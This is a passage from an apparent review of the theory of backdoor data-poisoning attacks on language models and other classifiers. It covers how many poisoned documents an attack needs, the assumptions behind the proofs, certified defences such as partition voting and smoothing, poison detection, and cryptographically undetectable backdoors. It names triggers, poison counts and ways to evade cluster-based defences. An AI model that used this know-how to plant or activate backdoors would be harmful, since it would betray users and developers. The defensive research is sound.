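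In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean data counteracts the trigger because the data varies along the trigger's direction. If that variation shrinks to zero, the trigger needs almost no strength at any ρ under their formula. Similarly, the amount of clean data doesn't affect Peinemann and colleagues' one-poison attack along a direction unused by the clean data.

A penalty on large weights can also make the fraction matter. In the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, and in Peinemann and colleagues' classifier, the loss is a sum over examples and the penalty is fixed, so clean examples without the trigger don't weaken the poison's influence. If the learner minimises the average loss instead, as in Flynn and colleagues' analysis, each poisoned example counts for less as n grows. Then c is proportional to n, and m/(m + c) depends only on ρ. Which version better describes a language model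 depends on its optimiser and how long it trains, so we can't infer the constant count from either.

The simple calculation fits several of the measurements. It implies that the backdoor should appear after a certain number of poisoned documents, that a higher learning rate should reduce this number, and that later clean training should weaken the backdoor if κ is above zero. The slow decline in the Pythia experiments suggests that clean text erases the association only gradually. The number of poisoned documents needed would then be roughly constant over a limited range of corpus sizes, but it may eventually have to grow, as the drop in Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning runs with 500 poisoned examples shows.

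But the simple calculation doesn't closely match the experiments. It implies that a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate should cut the required number of documents by a factor of about sixteen, whereas the actual reduction was 4.5-fold. By the same calculation, if 250 documents brought the association to 90%, 100 would bring it to 60%. Such a gradual curve doesn't explain why 100 documents had so little effect on the models that 250 reliably backdoored.

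Li and Liu's analysis of a convolutional network suggests how a threshold could arise. The network's response to the trigger accelerates after a training time of order 1/(ρα³σ₀), where σ₀ is the size of the starting weights. If a model goes through its corpus once, training time is proportional to the number of examples processed. Multiplying by the poisoned fraction ρ gives the number of poisoned examples processed before the acceleration, which is of order 1/(α³σ₀) and does not depend on ρ. The calculation therefore gives both a constant count and a sudden onset. However, it extends a result about early training to one-pass training of a different kind of network, and Li and Liu's theorem still requires ρα² to be large relative to 1/K, where K is the number of clean features.

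Theory gives more support to the idea that the required number of poisoned documents is constant than to any particular number. Clean data that rarely involves the trigger can have almost no effect on the backdoor, and several simplified models formalize this. By the same reasoning, clean data should dilute the poison more when the trigger resembles ordinary text, such as a common phrase. The measured thresholds range from 50–90 examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo's language switch to at least 750 for the credential-stealing command. No theorem predicts either threshold, the failure of 250 documents in Hu and colleagues' assistants, or the finding that models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters need the same amount of poison.

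Theory helps explain why such small amounts of poison leave normal behaviour intact. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared language models trained with and without random poison, and found that the poison increased perplexity on clean text by an amount roughly proportional to ρ^a, where a depended on the model and the length of training. For a given model, a fixed number of poisoned documents would then do less damage to normal behaviour as the clean data grew, because ρ = m/n would fall.

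The values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, which ordinary smooth models can't explain. In such a model, a little poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ρ. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ρ². Halder and colleagues obtained other exponents in a regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. If q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33. In their experiments, they used more poison than a typical backdoor attack and did not measure attack success, so applying the power law to 250 documents is an extrapolation.

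## Which assumptions do the proofs need, and do they hold?

A language model trained on web text meets few of the conditions in the theorems on backdoor attacks. The main analyses assume the following:

| Analysis | Learner | Clean data | Trained parameters | Trigger | Labels on the poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | any class that contains the true classifier | any distribution | all, with a perfect fit | any change that keeps the true label | false | a backdoor can exist if memorization capacity is at least one |
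| Peinemann and colleagues | linear models, wide ReLU networks | inputs of limited length | all | a very long vector in a random direction | attacker's choice | one poisoned example can be enough |
| Wang and colleagues | any learner whose error shrinks with n | sparser away from the class averages | unspecified | a fixed vector added to the input | always the target | bounds on clean and triggered error |
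| Flynn and colleagues | linear, convex loss | two normal clusters | all | a fixed vector added to the input | false | attack success peaks at a finite training strength |
| Seddik and Seddik | one quadratic neuron | two normal clusters | all but the feature direction | a fixed vector added to the input | false | a learned feature lowers the required strength |
| Li and Liu | small convolutional network | perpendicular features plus noise | filters | one patch | false | training learns the trigger before the classes |
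| Wang and Arora | one attention head | fixed class signals plus normal noise | attention vector | identical tokens of strength α | false | training produces the backdoor within limits on α and ρ |

Some of these assumptions only simplify the calculations, and the conclusion holds without them. Others determine the conclusion, so replacing one with an equally reasonable assumption can reverse it.

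### Assumptions that mostly simplify the proofs

Assuming normally distributed data simplifies the algebra. A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, so Flynn and colleagues can write accuracy as Φ of a single ratio. Their formulas contain only averages and covariances, yet closely predicted the results on real photographs. Wang and colleagues use normality only to calculate a required trigger strength. Their general bounds need the data to get sparser along any line leading away from a class average, but only at large distances.

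The shape of the data distribution affects how strong the trigger must be. Suppose the data follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution. The overlap between clean and triggered inputs then falls like α⁻³, where α is the trigger strength, instead of exponentially in α². If the clean model's risk falls like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, the bound requires α to grow like n^(1/6). Going from a thousand training examples to a million would triple the required trigger strength, whereas for normal data it would increase by 41%.

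Several proofs also assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. This removes a cross term from the formulas and separates backdoors from ordinary mistakes. Seddik and Seddik give an exact formula for any angle between the trigger and the class difference. If a classifier trained without poison has S = 1.5, a trigger of effective length 3 that points partly towards the target class, with a cosine of 0.5 after adjusting for the noise, already works on half of the inputs. A word like "wonderful" would have this kind of effect in a film review, while "cf" should come close to meeting the assumption.

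With two labels, the model's output is a single number and the attacker only has to change its sign. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and an attack may need a long sequence of them. The theorem for generative models by Wang and colleagues does not require two labels, and it allows the attacker to pair the trigger with any output. They tested it on an image generator that normally draws the digit named by a label from 0 to 9. They added a label, "10", and trained the generator to respond to it by drawing a 7 with a square patch in the corner. The generator drew the patched 7 accurately, and its other digits remained close to the clean training images.

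The length of the output can still change how much poison an attack needs. If a harmful command has 20 tokens and the backdoored model gets each one right 95% of the time, it produces the whole command only 36% of the time. Gibberish is an easier goal because it doesn't require any particular token. Some long outputs are also easier than this calculation suggests, because the model predicts each token partly from those it has already written. After a few words of French, it is more likely to continue in French even if the trigger no longer has any influence. A classification theorem therefore comes closest to describing the first token of the attacker's output.

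The remaining assumptions can change a conclusion as well as its constants.

### A trigger of any strength

The attention theorem assumes the attacker can make the trigger as strong as necessary. For a 1,000-token input, Wang and Arora's example scaling suggests a trigger about 1,000 times as strong as the class signal, with one poisoned example in a million, up to unknown constants.

Triggers like that aren't possible in text, because transformers repeatedly rescale token vectors to a roughly standard length. A trigger's vector is therefore about as long as any other token's. It can be much longer than the class signal only if the signal is a small part of an ordinary token's vector and the rest is noise. For α = 1,000, the signal would have to be about a thousandth of the vector's length, which means a squared signal-to-noise ratio of about 10⁻⁶.

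The original task would be hard for the head to learn from such a weak signal. In Sakamoto and Sato's analysis, accuracy on new inputs becomes hard to achieve once the squared ratio falls far below 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in a token's vector. If the squared ratio has to stay near or above that level, α can't be much larger than d^(1/4), which is about 5 for BERT's 768 coordinates and 8 for a model with 4,096. A strength of 1,000 would require about a trillion coordinates. This estimate ignores constants and combines two theorems about somewhat different data, but modest corrections wouldn't close such a large gap. Repeating the trigger would lower the required strength but make the trigger more conspicuous.

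The suggested poison fraction is just as far from those used in most experiments. At that fraction, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples would contain a tenth of a poisoned example. Kirci and Gursoy backdoored BERT on 234-word reviews with ρ = 2%, roughly a thousand times what the same scaling suggests for that length, and clean accuracy barely changed. Their poisoned examples had correct labels, so they did not work against the class signal as falsely labeled ones do. Even so, the result shows that an attack can succeed far outside the example's range.

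The theorem also assumes that the attacker sets the trigger's strength before training. But a language model learns the vector for each token during training. If "cf" never occurs in clean text, only poisoned examples provide evidence about what its vector should be. Training could turn this vector towards a direction that later layers respond to strongly, even if rescaling keeps its length fixed. The trigger's effective strength would then depend partly on the poisoning, so a minimum strength calculated for fixed token vectors might not apply.

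### One layer of independent tokens

With one layer and one head, a token's attention score depends on that token alone, so the formula for the attention vector's gradient is simple enough to track through training. In a deeper model, each layer changes the vectors that the next layer takes as input, and the proof would have to track those changes too.

BERT seems to use its extra layers to recognise triggers. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), BERT splits a trigger into two pieces, "u" and "##w". In the backdoored model's first three layers, "u" attends to "##w". In layers seven to twelve, the special classification token attends strongly to "u" and mostly ignores "##w". The clean model's classification token has no such focus in those layers. The early layers may therefore combine the pieces into one trigger, which the later layers then select. The attention maps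 alone don't establish that this sequence makes the attack work.

A single head can't combine pieces in this way, so ordinary words containing one of the pieces would also push the answer towards the attacker's label. A deep model can respond to the combination without responding to the separate pieces, so the one-layer theorem probably underestimates how well an attacker can hide a trigger made from common pieces. The theorem may still describe a component of a real backdoor, since *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* presents a method for tracing backdoors in language models to particular attention heads.

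Wang and Arora also assume that the noise in each token is independent. This makes the trigger the only strong pattern that poisoned examples share, apart from the class signals. In real text, however, words also depend on their neighbours.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that in models that match images with text, the vectors for a prompt's tokens tend to become highly similar when the prompt contains the trigger. If they became identical, an attention head would output the same average regardless of the weights it gave them. Token selection in that layer would then have no effect on the answer, although selection in earlier layers could have spread the trigger's influence to the other tokens. The attack would still work, but the theorem's explanation of how it works at that layer would be wrong.

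### A simple starting point

Proofs about gradient descent are easiest when training starts from weights that are zero, or random and very small. An attention head then attends equally to every token, so the direction of the first step is simple to calculate. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a model that already attends to some tokens much more than others. In the clean text encoder examined in *Assimilation Matters*, attention goes mainly to a marker that opens every prompt, while in the backdoored encoder it shifts to the trigger.

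This marker could slow the attack, and the data in the attention theorem contains nothing like it. In a single attention head, a token influences updates to the attention vector in proportion to the attention it already receives. Suppose the opening marker gets 90% of the attention in a 20-token prompt. The trigger then starts with about 0.5%, instead of the 5% it would get if attention were spread evenly, so its initial influence is about ten times weaker. Tarzanagh and colleagues' general convergence guarantee also requires the attention vector to start close to a suitable solution, and a pretrained model may start close to a different one.

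Pretraining can also help the attacker by supplying features that already respond to the trigger. The gap that Seddik and Seddik find between feature learning and fixed features might then disappear. In Hayase and Oh's experiments, poison designed around a trained network's features worked far better than poison designed around its randomly initialized features.

Some theorems apply to pretrained models in a restricted setting. The bounds by Wang and colleagues allow the input to be a vector of features computed by another network, so they cover a new classifier trained on top of a frozen model if the features meet their other conditions. The relevant low-variance directions are then those of the features, and an attacker who can only edit text may be unable to shift the features along them.

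### Training that reaches an optimum

Many of the proofs describe only the end point of training. Manoj and Blum assume a perfect fit to the training data. Flynn and colleagues, like Seddik and Seddik, calculate the exact minimum of a loss, and that minimum doesn't depend on the order of the examples or the number of updates. Pretraining, however, is often close to a single pass over the data, and it stops while the loss is still falling.

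Assuming that a model fits its training data perfectly can reverse a result. A very faint training trigger strengthens the attack on Hayase and Oh's kernel model, which must fit every example, but fails against Flynn and colleagues' linear classifier, which doesn't have to. Assuming unlimited data can hide effects such as the rise in that classifier's clean accuracy when the training trigger is stronger. A theorem about an optimum also can't represent the order of training, which determined whether clean fine-tuning data removed the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

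### Does pretraining behave like a smooth optimum?

The damage that poison does to clean performance provides an indirect test. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean loss is θ²/2 and the loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2. Training on a mixture with a share ρ of poison minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \rho\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2},$$

and the minimum is at θ = ρ. The clean loss there is ρ²/2, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage.

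Halder and colleagues prove the same law for any number of parameters. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss at its minimum, which measures its curvature, and let G be the same matrix for the loss used to evaluate the model. If g is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients at that point, then

$$\theta_\rho - \theta_0 \approx -\rho H^{-1}g, \qquad \text{increase in clean loss} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g.$$

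The proof requires smooth losses, positive curvature in every direction, and a clean model that minimizes both the training loss and the evaluation loss. Under these conditions, the damage can contain only whole powers of ρ, and the linear term is zero.

To test whether language models follow this law, the researchers trained transformers with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, modelled on OLMo, an open family of language models. They inserted chat-style documents into the training data in which the user's message contained a rare character repeated ten times and the reply was random text or a French translation. They compared each poisoned model with a clean model that had the same architecture, amount of training and schedule. The comparison produced fractional exponents, so real pretraining must violate at least one condition of the smooth theory.

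Their explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful signal. They study a regression model that caps each example's influence at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more of the signal from extreme clean examples but gives poisoned examples more influence. Let q describe how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. With ample data, the cap removes signal in proportion to τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison shifts every parameter in proportion to ρτ. These two errors are equal when τ is proportional to ρ^(−1/q). The damage is the square of these errors, so it is proportional to ρ^(2−2/q).

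When the number of parameters grows with the data, each parameter has only a few clean examples to counteract a poisoned one. A share of parameters proportional to ρ then has an error of size τ, so the poison's damage is proportional to ρτ² instead of (ρτ)². Balancing this against a loss of clean signal proportional to τ^(−q) gives an exponent of q/(q + 2). The same learner's exponent therefore depends on whether data is ample or scarce, so theorems that assume unlimited data may give the wrong exponent for models with many parameters.

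No one sets such a cap in ordinary pretraining, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping early has a similar effect. Training quickly fits the parameters along directions where the loss is sharply curved, but barely moves them along nearly flat ones. With more training, the parameters also move along flatter directions, where a little poison can shift them a long way. This explanation requires many nearly flat directions, and Halder and colleagues found evidence of them in a model with 168 million parameters.

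The link to language models is still a hypothesis. After a fixed amount of training, the researchers approximate the damage as the sum of a term proportional to ρ and a term proportional to ρ². The new fractional exponent appears only if the length of training increases in a particular way as ρ shrinks. The experiments compared values of ρ at matched training times, which the researchers assume happened to fall near the required length.

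Some of the measurements could have a simpler explanation. Over a limited range, a sum of positive linear and quadratic terms can look like a single power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. The apparent exponent is 1.5 where the two terms are equal. Unfinished training could produce the linear term without any extreme examples. Halder and colleagues don't think the linear term alone can explain the results from their larger models. It also can't explain the results from their smaller models, where the exponent started near 1 and fell towards 0 as training continued. An exponent below 1 might instead mean that there was too much poison for an approximation designed for small ρ.

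The exponent affects how quickly the side effects of poison shrink as the poison fraction ρ falls. If ρ falls from 1% to 0.01%, the damage falls 10,000-fold under the smooth law and about 460-fold with an exponent of 1.33. Rare poison is hard to notice in either case. But Halder and colleagues warn that the measured law may not extend to very small poison fractions. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger, but the exponents describe only the damage on clean text, so we can't tell from them whether the trigger's success depends smoothly on ρ.

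## When can it be proved that an attack will fail?

An attack may still succeed when the assumptions of a theorem about successful attacks don't hold, so defenders need separate proofs that attacks fail. Manoj and Blum's impossibility theorem applies only to models without spare memorization capacity, which large transformers almost certainly have. Most work on guarantees therefore changes how models train and predict, so that attacks using a small amount of poison provably fail.

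For each test input, these certified defences prove that the prediction can withstand up to r poisoned examples. Most defences have no such proof. Researchers test them against known attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can often design a new attack that avoids it. For example, some defences look for poisoned examples that form a separate cluster in a network's internal features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers can defeat these defences by making the poisoned and clean clusters overlap. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that strong attacks tailored to uncertified text defences broke them easily.

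### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The simplest certified defence, from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), takes a majority vote of models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts using a number computed from that example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Inserting a new example therefore never moves the others. The defender also fixes the order of the examples and the random seed in training, so the same part always produces the same model.

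The proof assumes the worst, that a single inserted example gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so if the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the prediction is safe against r inserted examples whenever

$$V_1 - V_2 > 2r.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 models and the vote is 700 to 200, with 100 votes for other labels. After 249 insertions, the worst possible result is 451 to 449, so the prediction doesn't change. One more insertion could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as removing it and inserting another, which can affect two parts, so with the same vote the prediction is guaranteed against only 124 altered examples.

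The defender doesn't need clean data to calculate this. If the vote is 700 to 200 after an attacker has inserted up to 249 examples, the models would have chosen the same label without them.

The cost is that each model learns from a thousandth of the data. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the last column below is the number of inserted or deleted images at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified:

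| Dataset | Parts, k | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy on digits but far less on photographs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network reached 93% on CIFAR-10 even with poison in its training data. With voting, accuracy falls to 70%, and the protection covers only nine poisoned images out of 50,000. Splitting the training data into more parts doesn't always help, because weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winning margin.

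*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several models, but there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least b examples to learn, a training set of n examples can withstand only on the order of n/b poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of b examples gives n/b votes. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

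The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor trigger will fail, because it compares predictions on the same test input with and without the poisoned training data. For a review containing "cf", it guarantees only that the poison doesn't change the models' answer to that review, "cf" included. If a trigger already fools models trained on clean data, as "wonderful" might, the certified answer is still wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the trigger would fail without any poisoned training data.

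### Hiding the trigger in noise

Randomised smoothing can protect against changes to both the training data and the test input. The defender trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data, runs each one on a randomly altered copy of the test input, and takes the most common answer. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the altered copies look much the same with or without the attack, so each label's share of the vote can't change much.

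Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with random sampling. Each model gets k examples drawn at random, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. Suppose an attacker alters m of the n training examples by a distance of at most a each, leaves their labels alone, and adds a trigger of length at most b to the test input. A sample contains s altered examples with the binomial probability P(s), where each draw has a chance m/n of being altered. One of their bounds on the change in any label's share of the vote is

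$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left[\,2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,a^2+b^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

For example, let k = 100 and m/n = 1%, and let a and b both be half of σ. Then τ is about 0.27. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe, since the worst possible result is 53% to 47%, but a vote of 75% to 25% is not. Without noise, the defender would have to treat every sample containing an altered example as lost. That would be 63% of them, too many to certify anything. (The full method uses several bounds of this kind and certifies somewhat more.)

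The guarantee assumes the trigger is small. In their backdoor experiments on MNIST, Rose and Oprea allowed changes of length 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn one black pixel white, as in Gu and colleagues' first experiment, but a white two-by-two patch has length 2 and is not covered. Guarding against larger triggers requires more noise, which eventually makes the images impossible to classify. Guarding against false labels requires adding noise to the labels too, and this improved on plain sampling only in tasks with two classes.

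On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, more than 45% of test images were correctly classified and certified with 2% of the data poisoned. An earlier smoothing method, which trains every model on the whole dataset, could not certify any images when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. But a classifier that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be correct on about half of these images, and no poison could change its answers. The 45% result, which also required training 10,000 models, is therefore more an advance in method than a useful level of protection.

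Smoothing the test input can close the gap in partition certificates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two. If poison reaches at most R of N parts, and noise limits the trigger's effect on a clean model to τ_b, then the combined change in any label's share of the vote is at most

$$\frac{R}{N} + \left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\tau_b.$$

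The attacker may control a share R/N of the models, and the noise protects the rest. With 10 of 100 parts poisoned and a trigger half as long as σ, the bound is 0.28. The experiments again covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These defences all change the training method. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training by turning the search for the worst attack into an optimisation problem. The answer is exact, but solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the approach is far from practical for language models.

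### Certificates for text

Words can't be changed by small amounts that noise could hide, so text needs a different approach. In *TextGuard*, Pei and colleagues divide the vocabulary into groups and train one model per group, on versions of the reviews that contain only that group's words. The word "cf" belongs to one group, so only one model can learn it or respond to it. The attack provably fails if the trigger is shorter than a certain threshold.

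If the labels are correct, the number of reviews containing "cf" doesn't matter, because the training data stays the same for the models that don't read "cf". False labels are harder to contain because they reach every group. A trigger based on sentence structure or input length can't be confined to a single group. Using more groups strengthens the guarantee but lowers clean accuracy, because each model reads a smaller share of the words.

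Generated text raises another problem, since changing one token can change all those after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that no token in the output can change, from validity, a guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

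Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 500 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 300 votes for "Sorry", 200 for "I" and none for "Sure". An attacker who captures 50 votes might change the first token from "Sorry" to "I". To make "Sure" win, the attacker must capture at least 167 votes, taking some from each of the other two tokens. The first token is therefore stable against up to 49 poisoned examples, and "Sure" is ruled out for up to 166.

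In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to call software tools. Each copy trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, the certificate covered about 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The certificate applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so it doesn't make the other third of the tool calls any safer. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds.

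Certificates were much weaker for training on human preferences, where the researchers split the data into only 20 parts. Against nine poisoned examples, the first token was provably stable for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model, and the certificates covered less than one token on average. They were considerably stronger when the attacker had to use the same poison against many prompts at once. For batches of 100 prompts, at least 92% of first tokens were certified against a specified harmful token.

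Voting protected these models far better than the certificates guaranteed. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, it succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but at most 6% of the time on the 20-model vote. No proof guarantees this low rate, and an attack designed to fool many small models might succeed more often.

### Finding the poison

A defender who could identify the poisoned examples would not need hundreds of models. Manoj and Blum prove that poison can be detected if the defender knows which triggers the attacker might use and knows that these triggers never change an input's true label. The defender then trains for the lowest robust loss,

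$$L(h) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\text{patch}} \mathbf 1\bigl[h(\text{patch}(x_i)) \ne y_i\bigr],$$

where the maximum covers every permitted trigger, including no change at all. This is the share of training examples that at least one trigger can make h misclassify.

Suppose the permitted triggers include "cf". A robust classifier has to label a hostile review negative whether or not it contains "cf", so it disagrees with the false label on a poisoned copy. With enough poison, the robust loss can't get close to zero, and the defender rejects the dataset. If the loss gets close to zero, the classifier is robust and the defender can use it. The proof requires enough data and a finite VC dimension for the robust loss. Manoj and Blum saw the loss rise, as expected, when they added poison to MNIST.

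They also prove that filtering out poison and learning robustly are nearly the same problem. When the poisoned share ρ of the data is at most one third, if a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and leaves a set with low robust loss, minimising that loss gives a robust classifier. Conversely, a learner that stays robust when a share 2ρ of its data is poisoned can be turned into a filter for a share ρ, for ρ up to one sixth. The filter only has to remove enough poisoned examples for robust training to succeed.

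So, under these assumptions, a defender can't avoid the difficulty of filtering by switching to a robust learning method that doesn't filter. The equivalence concerns how much data is needed. It extends to computing time only when the robust loss is easy to minimise, as it is for linear classifiers with certain sets of triggers. For text, just listing the triggers would be hard, since they would have to include rare words, prose styles and input lengths.

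Khaddaj and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to predict "cat". But an honest photographer who supplied many pictures of cats in hats could have produced an identical dataset, so a detector that has only the data can't tell the two cases apart. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture is enough to make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball".

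Manoj and Blum's result is consistent with this argument because their defender has extra knowledge. A defender who knows that a hat never turns a dog into a cat can train a classifier to ignore hats without finding out who put them there.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. Under this assumption, they prove a guarantee for an algorithm that flags the examples carrying the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the algorithm flags the wrong examples. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a more effective trigger, but finding it does little to help a defender remove the attacker's backdoor.

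The strongest impossibility result concerns an attacker who trains the model and hands it over, rather than one who only poisons the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a backdoor from a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Anyone who could find an input on which the two models differ could also forge signatures, so under standard cryptographic assumptions no feasible amount of testing reveals the backdoor.

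Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in models that learn from randomly generated features by tampering only with the random numbers. The attacker still runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data. The backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data.

These results don't show that poisoned data can produce undetectable backdoors. An attacker who only supplies examples can't control the random numbers or insert a signature checker, and there is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce one. Certificates against poisoning don't protect against a dishonest trainer, because they assume the defender does the training.

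### Pretraining on web data

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only fine-tuning. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could control every vote.

Partitioning could in principle cover pretraining too. To withstand the 250 documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' models, a defender would need at least 501 parts and a unanimous vote. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of their largest run would leave about 520 million tokens per part. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters on each part, compared with 13 billion for the single model trained on all the data.

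The guarantee would also limit what the models could learn. If no set of 250 documents can change an answer, the answer can't depend on a fact that appears in only 250 documents. Khaddaj and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples. Much of what a language model learns from the web is probably this rare, and a certificate based on document counts would limit the influence of rare facts as much as that of rare poison.

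In practice, the vote might withstand far more than 250 poisoned documents. If each small model also needs about 250, an attacker would have to plant roughly 63,000 to control 251 of the 501 votes. But that estimate is based on attacks on much larger models, and a better attack could need fewer documents.

Defenders can prove more when they can trust part of the data. Levine and Feizi also studied attackers who can change labels but not images, so every model can learn its features from all the images. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, they certified half the test images against 392 false labels, and accuracy was 89%. The equivalent for a language model would be to pretrain once on vetted text and then train separate copies on different parts of the unvetted web text. The guarantee would hold only if the vetted text contained no poison, and each copy would still learn from only a small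 share of the unvetted text.

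## Why have attack experiments run ahead of theory?

Levine and Feizi published their voting defence, with its proof, in 2020. Manoj and Blum published their general account of when a backdoor attack can succeed in 2021, by which time experimenters had been planting backdoors for four years. The table below pairs attacks and theorems by date. Its entries are examples from each year, not necessarily the first of their kind. I took the dates for instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), preference training (training it towards answers that people prefer) and language-model pretraining from Souly and colleagues' review of earlier attacks.

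| Year | What attackers backdoored | What theorems covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | image classifiers | overall damage from corrupted data, without triggers |
| 2020 | BERT | the majority-vote defence |
| 2021 | models that match images with captions | any class of classifiers, with an idealised learner |
| 2023 | language models, through instruction tuning and preference training | kernel methods |
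| 2024 | language models, through pretraining | statistical bounds, small convolutional networks |
| 2025 | pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters | one attention head, one poisoned example in linear models |
| 2026 | assistants that run commands and call tools | exact formulas for linear classifiers and a quadratic neuron |

Li and Liu's theorem about convolutional networks came seven years after the first attacks on image classifiers, and Wang and Arora's theorem about attention came five years after Kurita and colleagues' backdoored BERT. The five-year figure understates the gap, because BERT has 144 attention heads and the theorem covers one. No theorem yet covers the pretraining of a language model.

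Theorists have repeatedly complained about the gap. In 2021, Manoj and Blum wrote that theoretical work explaining backdoor attacks "has been limited". In 2025, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues wrote in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, an early version of their one-poison paper, that theory could not yet predict whether poisoning would succeed, "not even for linear models". A year later, Flynn and colleagues still called existing work "largely empirical or reliant on lower dimensional bounds". They all had a reason to stress the gap, since they were presenting results meant to narrow it, but the dates support them.

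### Demonstrations and general claims

Experiments have run ahead partly because an experimenter needs only one success. Gu and colleagues built a few backdoors, which was enough to show that they were possible. Wang and Arora had to prove that training produces a backdoor for nearly every random draw of the data, at every combination of trigger strength and poison fraction within certain limits, whereas their own experiments covered three settings.

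This explains why demonstrations come first, but not a delay of five or seven years. It also applies only to demonstrations. The claim that the required number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant is general, and experiments can't easily establish it either. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to support it, all with the same kind of gibberish backdoor, and Hu and colleagues then found that 250 documents were not enough for a different backdoor.

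The cost of training limits attack experiments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a rigorous test of a backdoor requires training models from scratch, both to see what the poison does and to have a clean model for comparison. For leading language models, a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Experiments are therefore furthest ahead of theory in showing that attacks work, and much less far ahead in explaining what success depends on, because that takes many runs that differ in only one factor.

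### Following a model through training

Experimenters can also work without knowing how a model learns. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not require knowing the model's weights or design. They describe a 2023 attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make T5, an older language model, treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Someone with a working attack can try nearly the same method on the next model within weeks.

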